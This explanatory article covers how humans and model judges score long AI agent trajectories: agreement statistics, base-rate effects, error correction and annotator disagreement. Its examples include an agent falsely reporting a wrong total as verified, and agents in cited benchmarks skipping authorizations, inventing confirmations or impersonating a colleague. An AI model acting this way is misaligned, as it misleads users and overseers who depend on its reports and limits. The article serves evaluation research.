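# How reliably people and language models judge long agent trajectories

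## What is being judged, and how agreement is measured

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, click through web pages or edit files. It looks at the result of each action, chooses the next one, and repeats this loop until it declares the task finished or runs out of budget. The software around the model logs each run, and researchers call the full log a trajectory. It contains the task, the agent's messages, its tool calls, their results (the observations) and the final answer. People read trajectories to find out whether the agent did its job. Often they have another language model, called a model judge, read all or part of the trajectory and return a verdict.

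Benchmark builders rely on such verdicts when a task is hard to check with a script. A script can test whether a file holds the right value, but it is harder to write when a task has several valid outcomes. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet whose records may be in any order. Developers who train agents use the verdicts to choose which runs a new model should imitate, or turn them into rewards for reinforcement learning. Safety evaluators want to know whether the agent did damage while carrying out the task. OS-Harm, a safety benchmark cited in *AgentHorizon*, uses an automated judge for this, which its creators checked against human annotations.

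### A trajectory and its steps

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to total a shop's March refunds in euros, write the result to report.md and leave the source file, refunds.csv, unchanged.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the folder | refunds.csv, rates.csv |
| 2 | Open the first 20 lines of refunds.csv | Columns for date, amount and currency; all 20 rows are in euros |
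| 3 | Write a script that adds up the amount column for March | Script saved |
| 4 | Run the script | 18,420.50, no error message |
| 5 | Compare the number of March rows in the file with the number the script used | 212 in both |
| 6 | Write the total to report.md | File saved |
| 7 | Reopen report.md | The line is there |
| 8 | Tell the user that the total is ready and verified | Run ends |

Further down the file, 14 of the March refunds are in dollars, and the script adds them as if they were euros, so the total is wrong. Nothing crashes, and the check at step 5 passes because it only counts rows. A reviewer who reads only the closing message (the agent's self-report) sees a task reported as finished and verified. To catch the error, the reviewer has to notice the column heading at step 2 and see that the code at step 3 is missing a currency conversion.

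Each row of the table is a step, usually one action with its result, but papers define steps differently. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, write a web agent's trajectory as a sequence o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ, where o is what the browser showed, a is the action and r is the agent's reasoning for it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) combines thought, action and observation into a single step. The definition can double the number of steps. For example, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a run with 201 logged events but only 98 agent actions.

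Real trajectories are far longer than eight steps. The 1,140 failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) have a median of 145 recorded steps. In AgentHorizon the median is 121, and 83 items have 200 or more, but people performed those tasks and the models only judged the recordings. Much of the length is repetition. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, reports a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 compared hotel rates for a birthday weekend in New York for 140 steps, then reached its 200-step limit without writing the trip summary the user had asked for.

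### Four questions about the same run

The most common question is whether the run succeeded. The answer is an outcome verdict, a single label for the whole trajectory. For the refund run, that label is "failure".

A judge can also label every step. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) split each computer task into subgoals and had annotators mark, for each step, which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Careful readers can reasonably disagree about some of these labels. As the paper acknowledges, an edit that adds both a function and a bug to a program can count as progress or not. Step 6 of the refund run is also ambiguous, because the agent correctly copies a wrong number.

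Someone who wants to repair the agent needs to know which step caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues define the root-cause step as the earliest one that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. Later steps that only carry the error along don't qualify, so the root cause in the refund run is step 3, not step 6. They also surveyed earlier datasets and found a rival definition, the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. That would move the label to step 8, since the agent could have corrected the total at any time before it signed off. Two annotators who use different definitions will disagree about the refund run even if both read it correctly.

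The remaining question is whether the agent did something forbidden or harmful, which it can do even when it completes the task. Suppose the script had converted the dollars properly and then saved the converted table over refunds.csv. The total would be right, but the agent would have broken an explicit instruction. Wang, Wen and colleagues define a task as complete if the goal holds in the final state. Policy-compliant completion also requires that every action was authorized and that the task's fixed conditions held throughout. In their 201-event example, only two actions changed anything outside the agent, and both were mistakes. The agent was supposed to ask a colleague where some code was, but it renamed its own chat account to the colleague's name, asked someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply.

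Benchmarks differ on whether side effects count toward the outcome verdict. AgentRewardBench asks annotators about side effects separately, so a run can succeed and still be flagged for them. AgentHorizon counts a run with a bad side effect as a failure. Ignoring side effects therefore lowers a judge's outcome score on AgentHorizon but not on AgentRewardBench.

### Why a correct outcome can hide a bad process

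A check on the final state gives the same score to every path that ends there. In the refund task, if all the March rows had happened to be in euros, the same careless script would have produced the right total. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term Lucky Pass for the coding version of this, in which the final patch passes its tests after blind retries or repeated regressions, or without any verification. Its scoring method classed 122 of 1,136 passing runs as Lucky Passes, though the exact number depends on a cut-off fixed on a pilot set. Lucky Passes matter in practice because several training datasets keep every run that passes and treat them all as equally good examples.

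Rule-breaking is the more serious case. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the right end state but breaks a rule along the way, for example by skipping an authorization or inventing a confirmation. They estimate that 27 to 78% of all credited successes on a customer-service benchmark were corrupt. The estimate relies on judgments by a model, GPT-5, so any errors it made affect the result. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, 254 of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome broke at least one procedural rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission.

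Figures like these depend heavily on the choice of rules. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score contained a violation, but one of the rules forbids the agent from writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, and few users would mind if it did both.

A faulty step is also poor evidence of a failed run. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that 71% of successful coding runs had recovered from at least one error.

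### Scoring a judge against reference labels

To measure a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with reference labels, which they treat as correct. These usually come from an expert, or from several annotators who talked through their disagreements. If "success" is the positive class, a true positive (TP) is a successful run that the judge passes and a false positive (FP) is a failed run that it passes. A false negative (FN) is a successful run that it fails, and a true negative (TN) is a failed run that it fails. The usual measures follow:

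- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all runs.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the judge's passes that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real successes that it finds.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of failed runs that it lets through.
- Balanced accuracy = the mean of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%.
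- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which combines precision and recall. Macro-F1 computes F1 with each class in turn as the positive one and takes the mean, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Suppose 10 of 100 runs succeeded, and a judge passes 15, 8 of them correctly. Then TP = 8, FP = 7, FN = 2 and TN = 83. Accuracy is 91% and recall is 80%, but precision is 53%. The false-positive rate is 7 out of 90, or about 8%. F1 is 0.64 for successes and 0.95 for failures, so macro-F1 is 0.79. Balanced accuracy is 86%. How much these measures differ for the same set of verdicts depends on how common success is.

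Which metric matters depends on the use. AgentRewardBench ranks judges by precision because the judged runs may be used for training, where each false positive adds a failed run to the examples a model learns to imitate. In work on error detection, the positive class is often "contains an error", so a false positive is a false alarm about a sound run. The same precision can therefore mean nearly opposite things in two papers. For root causes, the score is usually accuracy on the step number, with either an exact match or some tolerance. LongRCA Bench reports both and allows five steps either way.

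### Agreement between raters

Often no reference label exists, or its quality is in doubt. It is then natural to measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often two people or models who judge independently give the same label. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, but raters who hardly look at the trajectories will still agree often if they both say "failure" most of the time.

Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give it as

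κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement to expect by chance. To get pₑ for two raters, multiply the share of runs that the first rater passed by the share that the second passed, do the same for failures, and add the two products. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value means that the raters agreed less often than chance would have them do.

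Suppose two raters label 100 trajectories and agree on 92 of them. The eight disagreements split evenly, four each way.

| | Both pass | Both fail | Disagree | Raw agreement | pₑ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 46 | 46 | 8 | 92% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Mostly failures | 2 | 90 | 8 | 92% | 0.887 | 0.29 |

In the balanced set, each rater passes 50 runs and fails 50. Chance agreement is pₑ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so κ = (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84. In the other set, each rater passes 6 runs and fails 94. Chance agreement is then pₑ = 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8872, so κ = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29.

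The second pair is much worse for finding passes, since each rater found six and only two were the same. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting agreement for each class beside κ. Agreement on passes is twice the number of joint passes, divided by that same figure plus the number of disagreements. In the lopsided set this is 4/12, or 33%, while agreement on failures is 96%.

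The same effect appears in real data from two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs. The vets agreed on 88% of the eyes, but κ was only 0.18 because almost every eye was healthy enough for breeding. Rebalancing the classes while keeping the number of agreements the same raised κ to 0.77. So a κ from a set where agents nearly always fail can't be compared with a κ from a balanced set, and the scales that label values "fair" or "substantial" are, in the paper's words, "somewhat arbitrary". An adjusted version, 2pₒ − 1, removes the effect of class balance. But it gives 0.84 for both sets above, which hides the difference that matters to a reader looking for rare successes.

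For more than two raters there is Fleiss' κ, which Sahoo and colleagues use for seven annotators. It keeps the same formula and changes how the two ingredients come about. If J raters label one trajectory, and n₁ of them say pass and n₂ say fail, the agreement on that trajectory is the share of rater pairs that match:

P = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1)] / [J(J − 1)]

When three raters split two to one on a trajectory, one of the three pairs agrees, so P = 2/6 = 1/3. The observed agreement pₒ is the mean of P over all trajectories. To get pₑ, the labels of all raters are pooled, and the share of passes and the share of failures are each squared and then added. With more than two categories, the sums for P and pₑ have a term for each category.

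### Accuracy, agreement and repeatability

Accuracy measures how well a rater's judgments match the truth, or in practice the reference labels. Agreement measures how well they match another rater's judgments, and repeatability how well they match the rater's own on a second reading of the same trajectories. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. For example, two reviewers who trust the self-report will both wrongly pass the refund run. Repeatability guarantees even less, because a judge that answers "success" to everything is perfectly repeatable.

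Low agreement, however, limits accuracy. When two raters give opposite pass-or-fail verdicts on a run, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 8 runs in 100, their average accuracy can be at most 96%. The same limit applies when one model judge reads each trajectory twice, and model judges do vary between readings. To sort the AgentHorizon tasks by difficulty, Lù and colleagues took eight verdicts per task from each of three models and counted how many of the 24 matched the reference label.

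## What the arithmetic of error implies for long trajectories

How far to trust a judge's flags depends on its error rate, the length of the runs, how rare faults are and the quality of the reference labels. Simple algebra gives the effect of each, but the actual error rates and how often errors coincide have to be measured. The round numbers in the worked examples are invented.

### Small step errors add up

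Suppose a judge checks a run step by step and wrongly flags a share a of the sound steps. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one step in a clean run of n steps is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If the judge wrongly flags 1% of sound steps (a = 1%) and its errors are independent, it would flag at least one step in 8% of clean 8-step runs, 39% of clean 50-step runs and 87% of clean 200-step runs. A developer who discards every run with a flagged step would then lose most of the clean 200-step runs. To keep false alarms to 5% of those runs, the judge could wrongly flag only about one sound step in 3,900.

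The 87% depends heavily on independence. In each row below, the judge wrongly flags 1% of sound steps on average, or two per run.

| Where the false flags fall | Clean 200-step runs with at least one |
|---|---|
| Independently on any step | 87% |
| In blocks, where one misreading affects ten steps in a row | 18% |
| Only in the most confusing tenth of runs, on 10% of their steps | 10% |

The error rate may also change with trajectory length. In *OSReward* (2026), the share of failed computer-use runs that judges marked as successful rose from 20% to 37% when runs exceeded 16 steps.

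One remedy is to set the alarm threshold on whole runs instead of single steps. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (*E-valuator*, 2025) studied models that estimate after every step how likely a run is to succeed. On a question-answering dataset, they rejected any run whose score ever fell below 0.4. They aimed to reject at most 40% of the successful runs but rejected 60%. Recalibrating the scores so that 0.4 meant a 40% chance of success didn't reliably keep false alarms under the target either, because every step gives a run another chance to fall below the threshold.

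The paper's method takes the most alarming value from each successful run in a labelled set and sets the threshold so that few of those values cross it. This works regardless of how the steps depend on each other, as long as new runs resemble the labelled ones. On the same dataset, it rejected 31% of successful runs and caught 78% of failing ones, against 84% for the raw scores. Stricter targets require more labelled runs. Under the paper's formula and its split of the error budget, a 5% target requires at least 116 successful runs.

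### A second check

Another remedy is to count a flag only if a second judge also raises it. If each judge wrongly flags 1% of sound steps and their errors are independent, both will flag the same sound step only once in 10,000 steps. About 2% of fault-free 200-step runs would then receive a false flag. The rule also lowers recall, since two independent judges that each catch 90% of faults would both catch only 81% of them.

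If two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the rate of shared false flags is a² + ρa(1 − a). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as they picked the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Using judges from different companies barely helped. Pairing a frontier model with a smaller open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07, though the smaller models were much less accurate.

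How to apply these figures to step checking is unclear. If steps are otherwise independent, a correlation of 0.56 would produce at least one shared false flag in 68% of clean 200-step runs, while the 7.7-fold ratio would produce one in 14%. Both figures describe the same data, but they give different predictions when the error rate drops from about 8% to 1%. Choosing between them would require measuring the judges on trajectories.

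Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With k = 9 and a mean correlation of 0.391, this gives the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. People disagree on some of the items, but Kohli estimates that item difficulty explains only 7% of the panel's overall shortfall. Hossain and colleagues caution that this equivalent vote count measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

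### Rare faults make most flags wrong

The next problem appears even when a judge gives a single verdict per run. Take 1,000 runs, of which 5% are faulty, and a judge with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 10%. It catches 45 of the 50 faulty runs and also flags 95 of the 950 sound ones, so only 45 of its 140 flags are right. In general, if π is the share of faulty runs, r the recall and f the false-positive rate,

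precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

Epidemiologists call this the positive predictive value of a test, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the same formula. Changing one input at a time shows which matters most.

| Case | Right flags / all flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% faulty, recall 90%, false positives 10% | 45 / 140 | 32% |
| Recall raised to 100% | 50 / 145 | 34% |
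| False positives cut to 1% | 45 / 54.5 | 83% |
| Half of all runs faulty | 450 / 500 | 90% |

Perfect recall hardly helps, because almost all the wrong flags come from the large group of sound runs. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about intrusion detection software and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such systems. The last row shows that a judge with 90% precision on a balanced test set can drop to 32% in deployment without getting any worse at reading trajectories. κ also falls when flawed runs are rare, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposes AC1 as a more stable coefficient.

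Faulty steps are even rarer than faulty runs. In a 200-step run with one faulty step, a judge that catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of sound steps produces an average of 0.9 correct flags and about 2 wrong ones. Its precision is 31%, even though the run is already known to contain an error. The result is much worse if the developer uses these step flags to screen the 1,000 runs and counts a run as faulty after a single flag. With independent errors and one bad step per faulty run, the judge flags about 872 runs, of which 49 are faulty. Under 6% of the flagged runs are therefore faulty, compared with 5% of all runs.

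A second judge helps more here because it reviews only the 140 flagged runs. If it has the same error rates as the first and errs independently, it also flags about 40 of the faulty runs and 10 of the sound ones, which raises precision to 81%. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.56, for both missed faults and false flags, precision reaches only 43%.

### Correcting a measured success rate

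In the example of 1,000 runs, the judge flagged 14% of them when 5% were faulty. Success rates have the same bias. Let θ be the true share of successful runs, s the judge's recall on successes (also called its sensitivity) and c its specificity, the share of failures that it fails. The judge then reports a success rate of

p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of successful trajectories (s = 0.9) and rejects 80% of failed ones (c = 0.8). An agent with a true success rate (θ) of 40% would then have a measured rate of 0.36 + 0.12, or 48%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would be underrated, at 83%. The two kinds of error cancel only at a true rate of two thirds. The judge also multiplies differences between agents by s + c − 1, here 0.7, so true rates of 40% and 50% are measured as 48% and 55%.

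Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, introduced for medical screening:

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, 0.28 / 0.70 gives back 40%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. People label a calibration set, the judge's verdicts on that set provide s and c, and the confidence interval takes in the uncertainty about both. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

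[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

where n is the number of judged runs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. Many older intervals treat s and c as known, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* points out.

With 1,000 judged runs and 100 labels of each kind, the corrected estimate is 40%, with a 95% interval of ±9 points. The uncorrected estimate is 48% ± 3 points, which looks more precise but excludes the true rate. With only ten labels of each kind, the corrected interval widens to ±24 points. Judging more runs can't make up for having too few labels. With 200 labels, even a million runs would leave an interval of ±7.5 points. In simulations with a slightly worse judge and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues found that the corrected intervals contained the true rate about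 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones nearly always missed it.

If people labelled 200 randomly chosen runs and reported the share of successes, the interval would be ±7 points, slightly narrower than the corrected judge's interval after it reads a million runs. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the judge to be worth using, even in the best case, where half the runs succeed. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this correction with other estimators that make better use of the same labels.

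The correction fails when s + c = 1. As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, the judge then passes successes and failures equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about the true success rate. When s + c is just above 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies any error in the inputs.

A less visible failure occurs when the judge's error rates differ between agents. Suppose two agents both succeed 40% of the time, but the second writes more convincing closing messages, so the judge's specificity is 0.8 for the first and 0.7 for the second. The reported rates are 48% and 54%. Correcting both with the first agent's error rates gives 40% and 49%, which widens the gap from 6 to 9 percentage points even though the agents succeed equally often.

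*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with real data from biology exam questions, on which Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included zero but ran from −64 to +53 points. For Gemma's answers, s + c − 1 was only 0.09. Fiedler recommends that authors publish this quantity, with an interval, for every model they compare, and weaken their claims if it is low or differs between models. The data are exam answers, but the same algebra applies to agents, whose trajectories may differ in length and style as well as in quality.

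Correcting for the judge's errors is also difficult when faults are rare. If the judge flags 14% of runs and its false-positive rate is exactly 10%, the formula gives the true fault rate of 5%. But 10 false flags on 100 labelled sound runs are compatible with a false-positive rate of about 5 to 17%. If that rate is 14% or higher, the corrected share of faulty runs is zero or negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to classify 65,704 pairs of items as similar or not, set negative estimates to zero, so a published zero can mean that the judge was too noisy to detect anything.

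### Noisy labels cap the score

All of this assumes that the labels are right. If a share e of binary labels is wrong, and the judge's errors are independent of the label errors, a judge with true accuracy A gets a measured accuracy of

A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e

The second term covers the cases where judge and label are both wrong and so agree. With e = 10%, a perfect judge scores 90% and a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 82%.

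Shared errors can reverse that ranking. If the 90% judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the annotators, it scores 100% and beats the perfect judge. If its mistakes never overlap with theirs, it scores 80%. Shared mistakes are plausible when the judge and the annotators both rely on the agent's self-report, or when annotators see a model's verdict before choosing a label.

A few dataset builders estimate the cap. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset of telephone speech, estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are right, based on one listener's check of 197 clips. A model that scored well above 97.1% would be reproducing labelling errors. The estimate is itself imprecise, since three of the listener's labels turned out to be wrong.

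When faults are rare, labeling errors lower measured recall much more than measured accuracy. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of the faulty runs and 10% of the sound ones in the earlier example of 1,000 runs, 50 of them faulty. They label 45 of the faulty runs and 95 of the sound ones as faulty. A perfect judge flags the 50 runs that are really faulty, which include only 45 of the 140 labeled faulty, so its measured recall is 32%.

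Label errors also affect the corrected success rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that sensitivity and specificity measured on imperfect labels describe the judge's agreement with the annotator rather than with the truth. If annotators err independently on 10% of runs, a researcher would measure about 0.80 and 0.75 for the judge with s = 0.9 and c = 0.8. With those values, the correction gives 42%, the share of runs the annotators would pass, instead of the true 40%. The paper also gives a correction for this, but it works only if the human error rates are known and human and judge err independently on runs with the same true outcome. For agent trajectories, the most direct evidence on human error comes from having several people label the same run.

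## How far human annotators agree when they label the same trajectory

Agreement between people who read the same run ranges from almost complete to less than half, and much of that spread seems to come from what they are asked. In OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues had two people independently name the subgoal an agent was pursuing at each step, and their labels reached a κ of 0.987. In LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues asked people which step caused a run to fail. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart.

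### A local question and a causal one

The OSWorld-Pro annotators worked from a list of subgoals for each of the 305 tasks, about nine per task. A language model drafted the lists, and people corrected them before anyone labelled a run. One annotator gave every step of a run the four labels in the table below, and a more experienced reviewer labelled the same run without seeing the annotator's labels. The runs averaged 55 steps, and none had more than 149.

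κ doesn't show how many steps remain in dispute. The last two columns below are estimates, not figures from the paper. They are calculated from the κ values and how often each label occurs, assuming that each annotator used each label at the same rate as the other.

| Label | κ | Steps labelled differently | Per 55-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 0.987 | about 1% | 0.6 |
| Subgoal feasible | 0.847 | about 4% | 2.2 |
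| Progress made | 0.869 | about 6% | 3.5 |
| Subgoal completed | 0.940 | about 1% | 0.6 |

Annotators probably disagree more often about progress than about feasibility, even though the progress label has a higher κ. The targeted subgoal was feasible at 85% of steps, and this imbalance lowers κ for the feasibility label.

The annotation rules leave little room for disagreement. A step can only target the same subgoal as the previous step or the next one on the list, so the annotator mainly decides when the agent moved on. If both annotators mark a subgoal as infeasible, the rules set progress and completion to "no", so one agreement counts as three. The company that managed the labelling also discarded every task whose goal scored below 5 out of 5 for clarity and safety. Annotators still need some judgment, because a feasible subgoal can look infeasible for several steps if, for example,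 the option it requires is inside an unopened submenu.

The labelling task in LongRCA Bench is much more open-ended. Twenty-two computer science graduate students read complete runs, knowing from the source benchmark's verdict that each had failed. They named the root-cause step and the role responsible, since several agents or components, such as a planner and a verifier, share the work in these runs, and they wrote a rationale citing evidence from the log. To help them navigate, a language model supplied factual summaries and was instructed to describe activity without judging root causes. Two or three people labelled each of 294 runs, which gives 310 pairs of labels to compare.

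Pairs of annotators blamed the same step 40.3% of the time and steps within five of each other 50.3% of the time, so few of their disagreements were between nearby steps. They blamed the same role 66.1% of the time. Based on the mix of roles in the final labels, chance alone would produce about 30% agreement, which would put κ for the role near 0.5. Pairs that blamed the same role also chose the same step in 59% of cases, compared with 4% for pairs that blamed different roles. Half of the pairs that blamed different roles chose steps at least 42 apart. In many of these cases, the two annotators probably disagreed about why the run failed.

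An example from the paper shows how this can happen. An agent plans a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale on a budget of $1,200. At step 72, a search returns prices for several places to stay. In steps 73 to 77, the agent notes five of them and treats each price as the total for two nights, although the benchmark defines it as the price per night. The reference label is step 73, the first of these notes. But the apartment in the final itinerary comes from step 74, and nothing in the log shows that the second note depends on the first. The agent recommends that apartment at step 83, the planner builds the rest of the budget on its price at step 86, and a verifier then approves the result.

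A careful reader could defend step 74 as the root cause. Someone who doesn't know the benchmark's pricing rule, which the search result never states, may see no error in either note and look for the cause much later in the run. The manager also corrects a different arithmetic mistake near the end, which makes the budget look checked. An OSWorld-Pro annotator can usually choose a label from the step, the screen and the subgoal list, but a reader naming a root cause must know what the correct value would have been, follow it through the run and rule out every earlier candidate.

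However, comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of the question, because LongRCA's runs are longer and its annotators typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on each, compared with 5 to 20 hours per task in OSWorld-Pro. Practice may also affect agreement. On the 100 runs that Zhang and colleagues used for calibration, 24.7% of pairs chose the same step. The team then refined how annotators navigated the logs and recorded evidence, and the same annotators reached 40.3% in the main round under the same definition. They read different runs in the two rounds, so part of the increase may come from easier cases.

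### Questions of intermediate difficulty

Other studies have measured agreement on narrower questions. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs and say what became of each one. They also built TrajErrBench, a set of 486 failed runs in which people marked the critical step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction could have turned the failure into a success. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 short runs, about half of them unsafe. Three graduate students labeled 50 of the unsafe runs for where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed.

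| Question | Material | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this step an error? | 1,373 steps in 50 runs | Fleiss' κ 0.54 | Qi and colleagues |
| Did the agent repair the error, did it persist, or did it have no effect? | 331 errors from those runs | Fleiss' κ 0.38 | Qi and colleagues |
| Which step was critical? | 400 customer-service runs, 29 steps on average | Fleiss' κ 0.91 | Qi and colleagues |
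| Which step was critical? | 86 coding runs, 120 steps on average | Fleiss' κ 0.67 | Qi and colleagues |
| Where did the risk come from? (8 options) | 50 unsafe runs | 85% match with reference | Li and colleagues |
| How did the agent fail? (14 options) | the same 50 runs | 67% match with reference | Li and colleagues |
| What harm followed? (10 options) | the same 50 runs | 85% match with reference | Li and colleagues |

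The first two rows help explain the low agreement in LongRCA Bench. Someone looking for a root cause has to find the errors, decide which ones the agent later repaired, and choose the earliest decisive error that it did not repair. The three annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as an error, even though each had to cite a violated instruction, a contradicted observation or a similar conflict. They agreed less on what became of an error, because judging that requires checking the rest of the run. For instance, a wrong count of search results is harmless if no later decision uses the count.

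The κ of 0.38 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of its method. According to the paper, a label counted only if all three annotators agreed on it, yet the published totals cover all 331 errors. If the annotators had agreed on every label from the start, κ would be 1, so their disagreements must have been resolved in a later step.

Several things may explain why annotators agreed better on the critical step than on either of its components. The runs came from different datasets, and a decisive error may be easier to notice than the other six or seven errors in a typical failed run. The TrajErrBench annotators also had more help, since they knew which database entries were wrong or which tests had failed and could read three language models' suggestions for the critical step. For an airline booking, a list of wrong entries may point almost directly to the mistaken change,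 while a failed test in a large code base gives much less information about which decision caused it.

The ATBench figures measure how often each student chose the reference label, whereas the LongRCA Bench figure measures how often two people chose the same label. The three ATBench students matched the reference failure mode in 70%, 60% and 72% of runs. If they erred independently and never chose the same wrong label, two of them would agree about 45% of the time on average. With only 14 labels available, they would sometimes choose the same wrong one, so actual agreement may be higher. It is probably still close to the 40.3% in LongRCA Bench, even though ATBench runs average only nine turns, so length is not the only source of disagreement. Li and colleagues attribute the lower match on failure modes to categories with similar meanings.

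People seem to agree more readily on whether a run was safe or successful, but the evidence in these studies is indirect. Five members of the ATBench team checked all 1,000 safe-or-unsafe verdicts and changed five. But each run had been generated to be either safe or unsafe, and automatic filters had already removed implausible runs, so few verdicts were likely to be borderline.

In OSWorld-Pro, annotators and reviewers agreed on whether the agent had completed a subgoal by the end of the run for 95.6% of subgoals. A verdict on the whole task combines about nine subgoal judgments. If disagreements were independent, two readers would agree on every subgoal in only about 66% of tasks. Disagreements probably cluster in confusing runs, which would raise that share.

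### What raises published agreement

Dataset builders have good reasons to discard unclear cases and to give annotators help. Both practices can also raise the agreement they report.

#### Dropping runs without a majority

For the coding part of TrajErrBench, three people labelled each of 110 runs. In 24 of them, all three chose different steps. Qi and colleagues left these out and computed agreement on the remaining 86, where 66.7% of pairs matched. (The paper's exact κ is 0.674, slightly above this, which is impossible if both come from the same counts. The difference is too small to matter here.)

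At least two of the three annotators agree on every run the filter retained, so at least one of the three pairs matches. Average pairwise agreement of 66.7% means that the annotators were unanimous on half of the 86 runs and split two to one on the other half.

| Outcome of three readings | Runs | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All three chose the same step | 43 | 129 of 129 |
| Two of three chose the same step | 43 | 43 of 129 |
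| All three chose different steps | 24 | 0 of 72 |
| All runs | 110 | 172 of 330 (52%) |

Pairs of annotators agreed 52% of the time across everything they read. According to the paper's main text, majority voting gave usable labels for 91.9% of the coding runs, but in the appendix that figure applies to the 86 retained runs and to a different label, the type of conflict behind the error. For the critical step, 78% of the original runs had a usable label.

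Leaving out the 24 runs probably removed the hardest cases, so the published κ applies to an easier set than the one the annotators started with. The exclusion is reasonable for a benchmark that scores one step as correct, because a run with three different answers would add mostly noise. But a developer debugging a new failed run can't tell in advance whether it belongs with the 78% that were kept or the 22% that were left out.

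OSWorld-Pro also filtered its tasks, but it did so before labelling, discarding those with unclear goals or with subgoals that didn't depend on one another. This avoids the circularity of measuring agreement on runs selected because annotators agreed on them, but the high κ values were still measured on well-specified tasks.

Qi and colleagues used a stricter rule in their study of individual errors, counting a step as wrong only if all three annotators independently marked it. This protects the dataset from one person's doubtful calls but loses real errors. If each annotator independently notices 80% of the real errors, requiring all three to agree keeps only 51% of them, while requiring two would keep 90%. A judge that finds an error only two annotators marked is then scored as raising a false alarm.

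#### Starting from a model's draft

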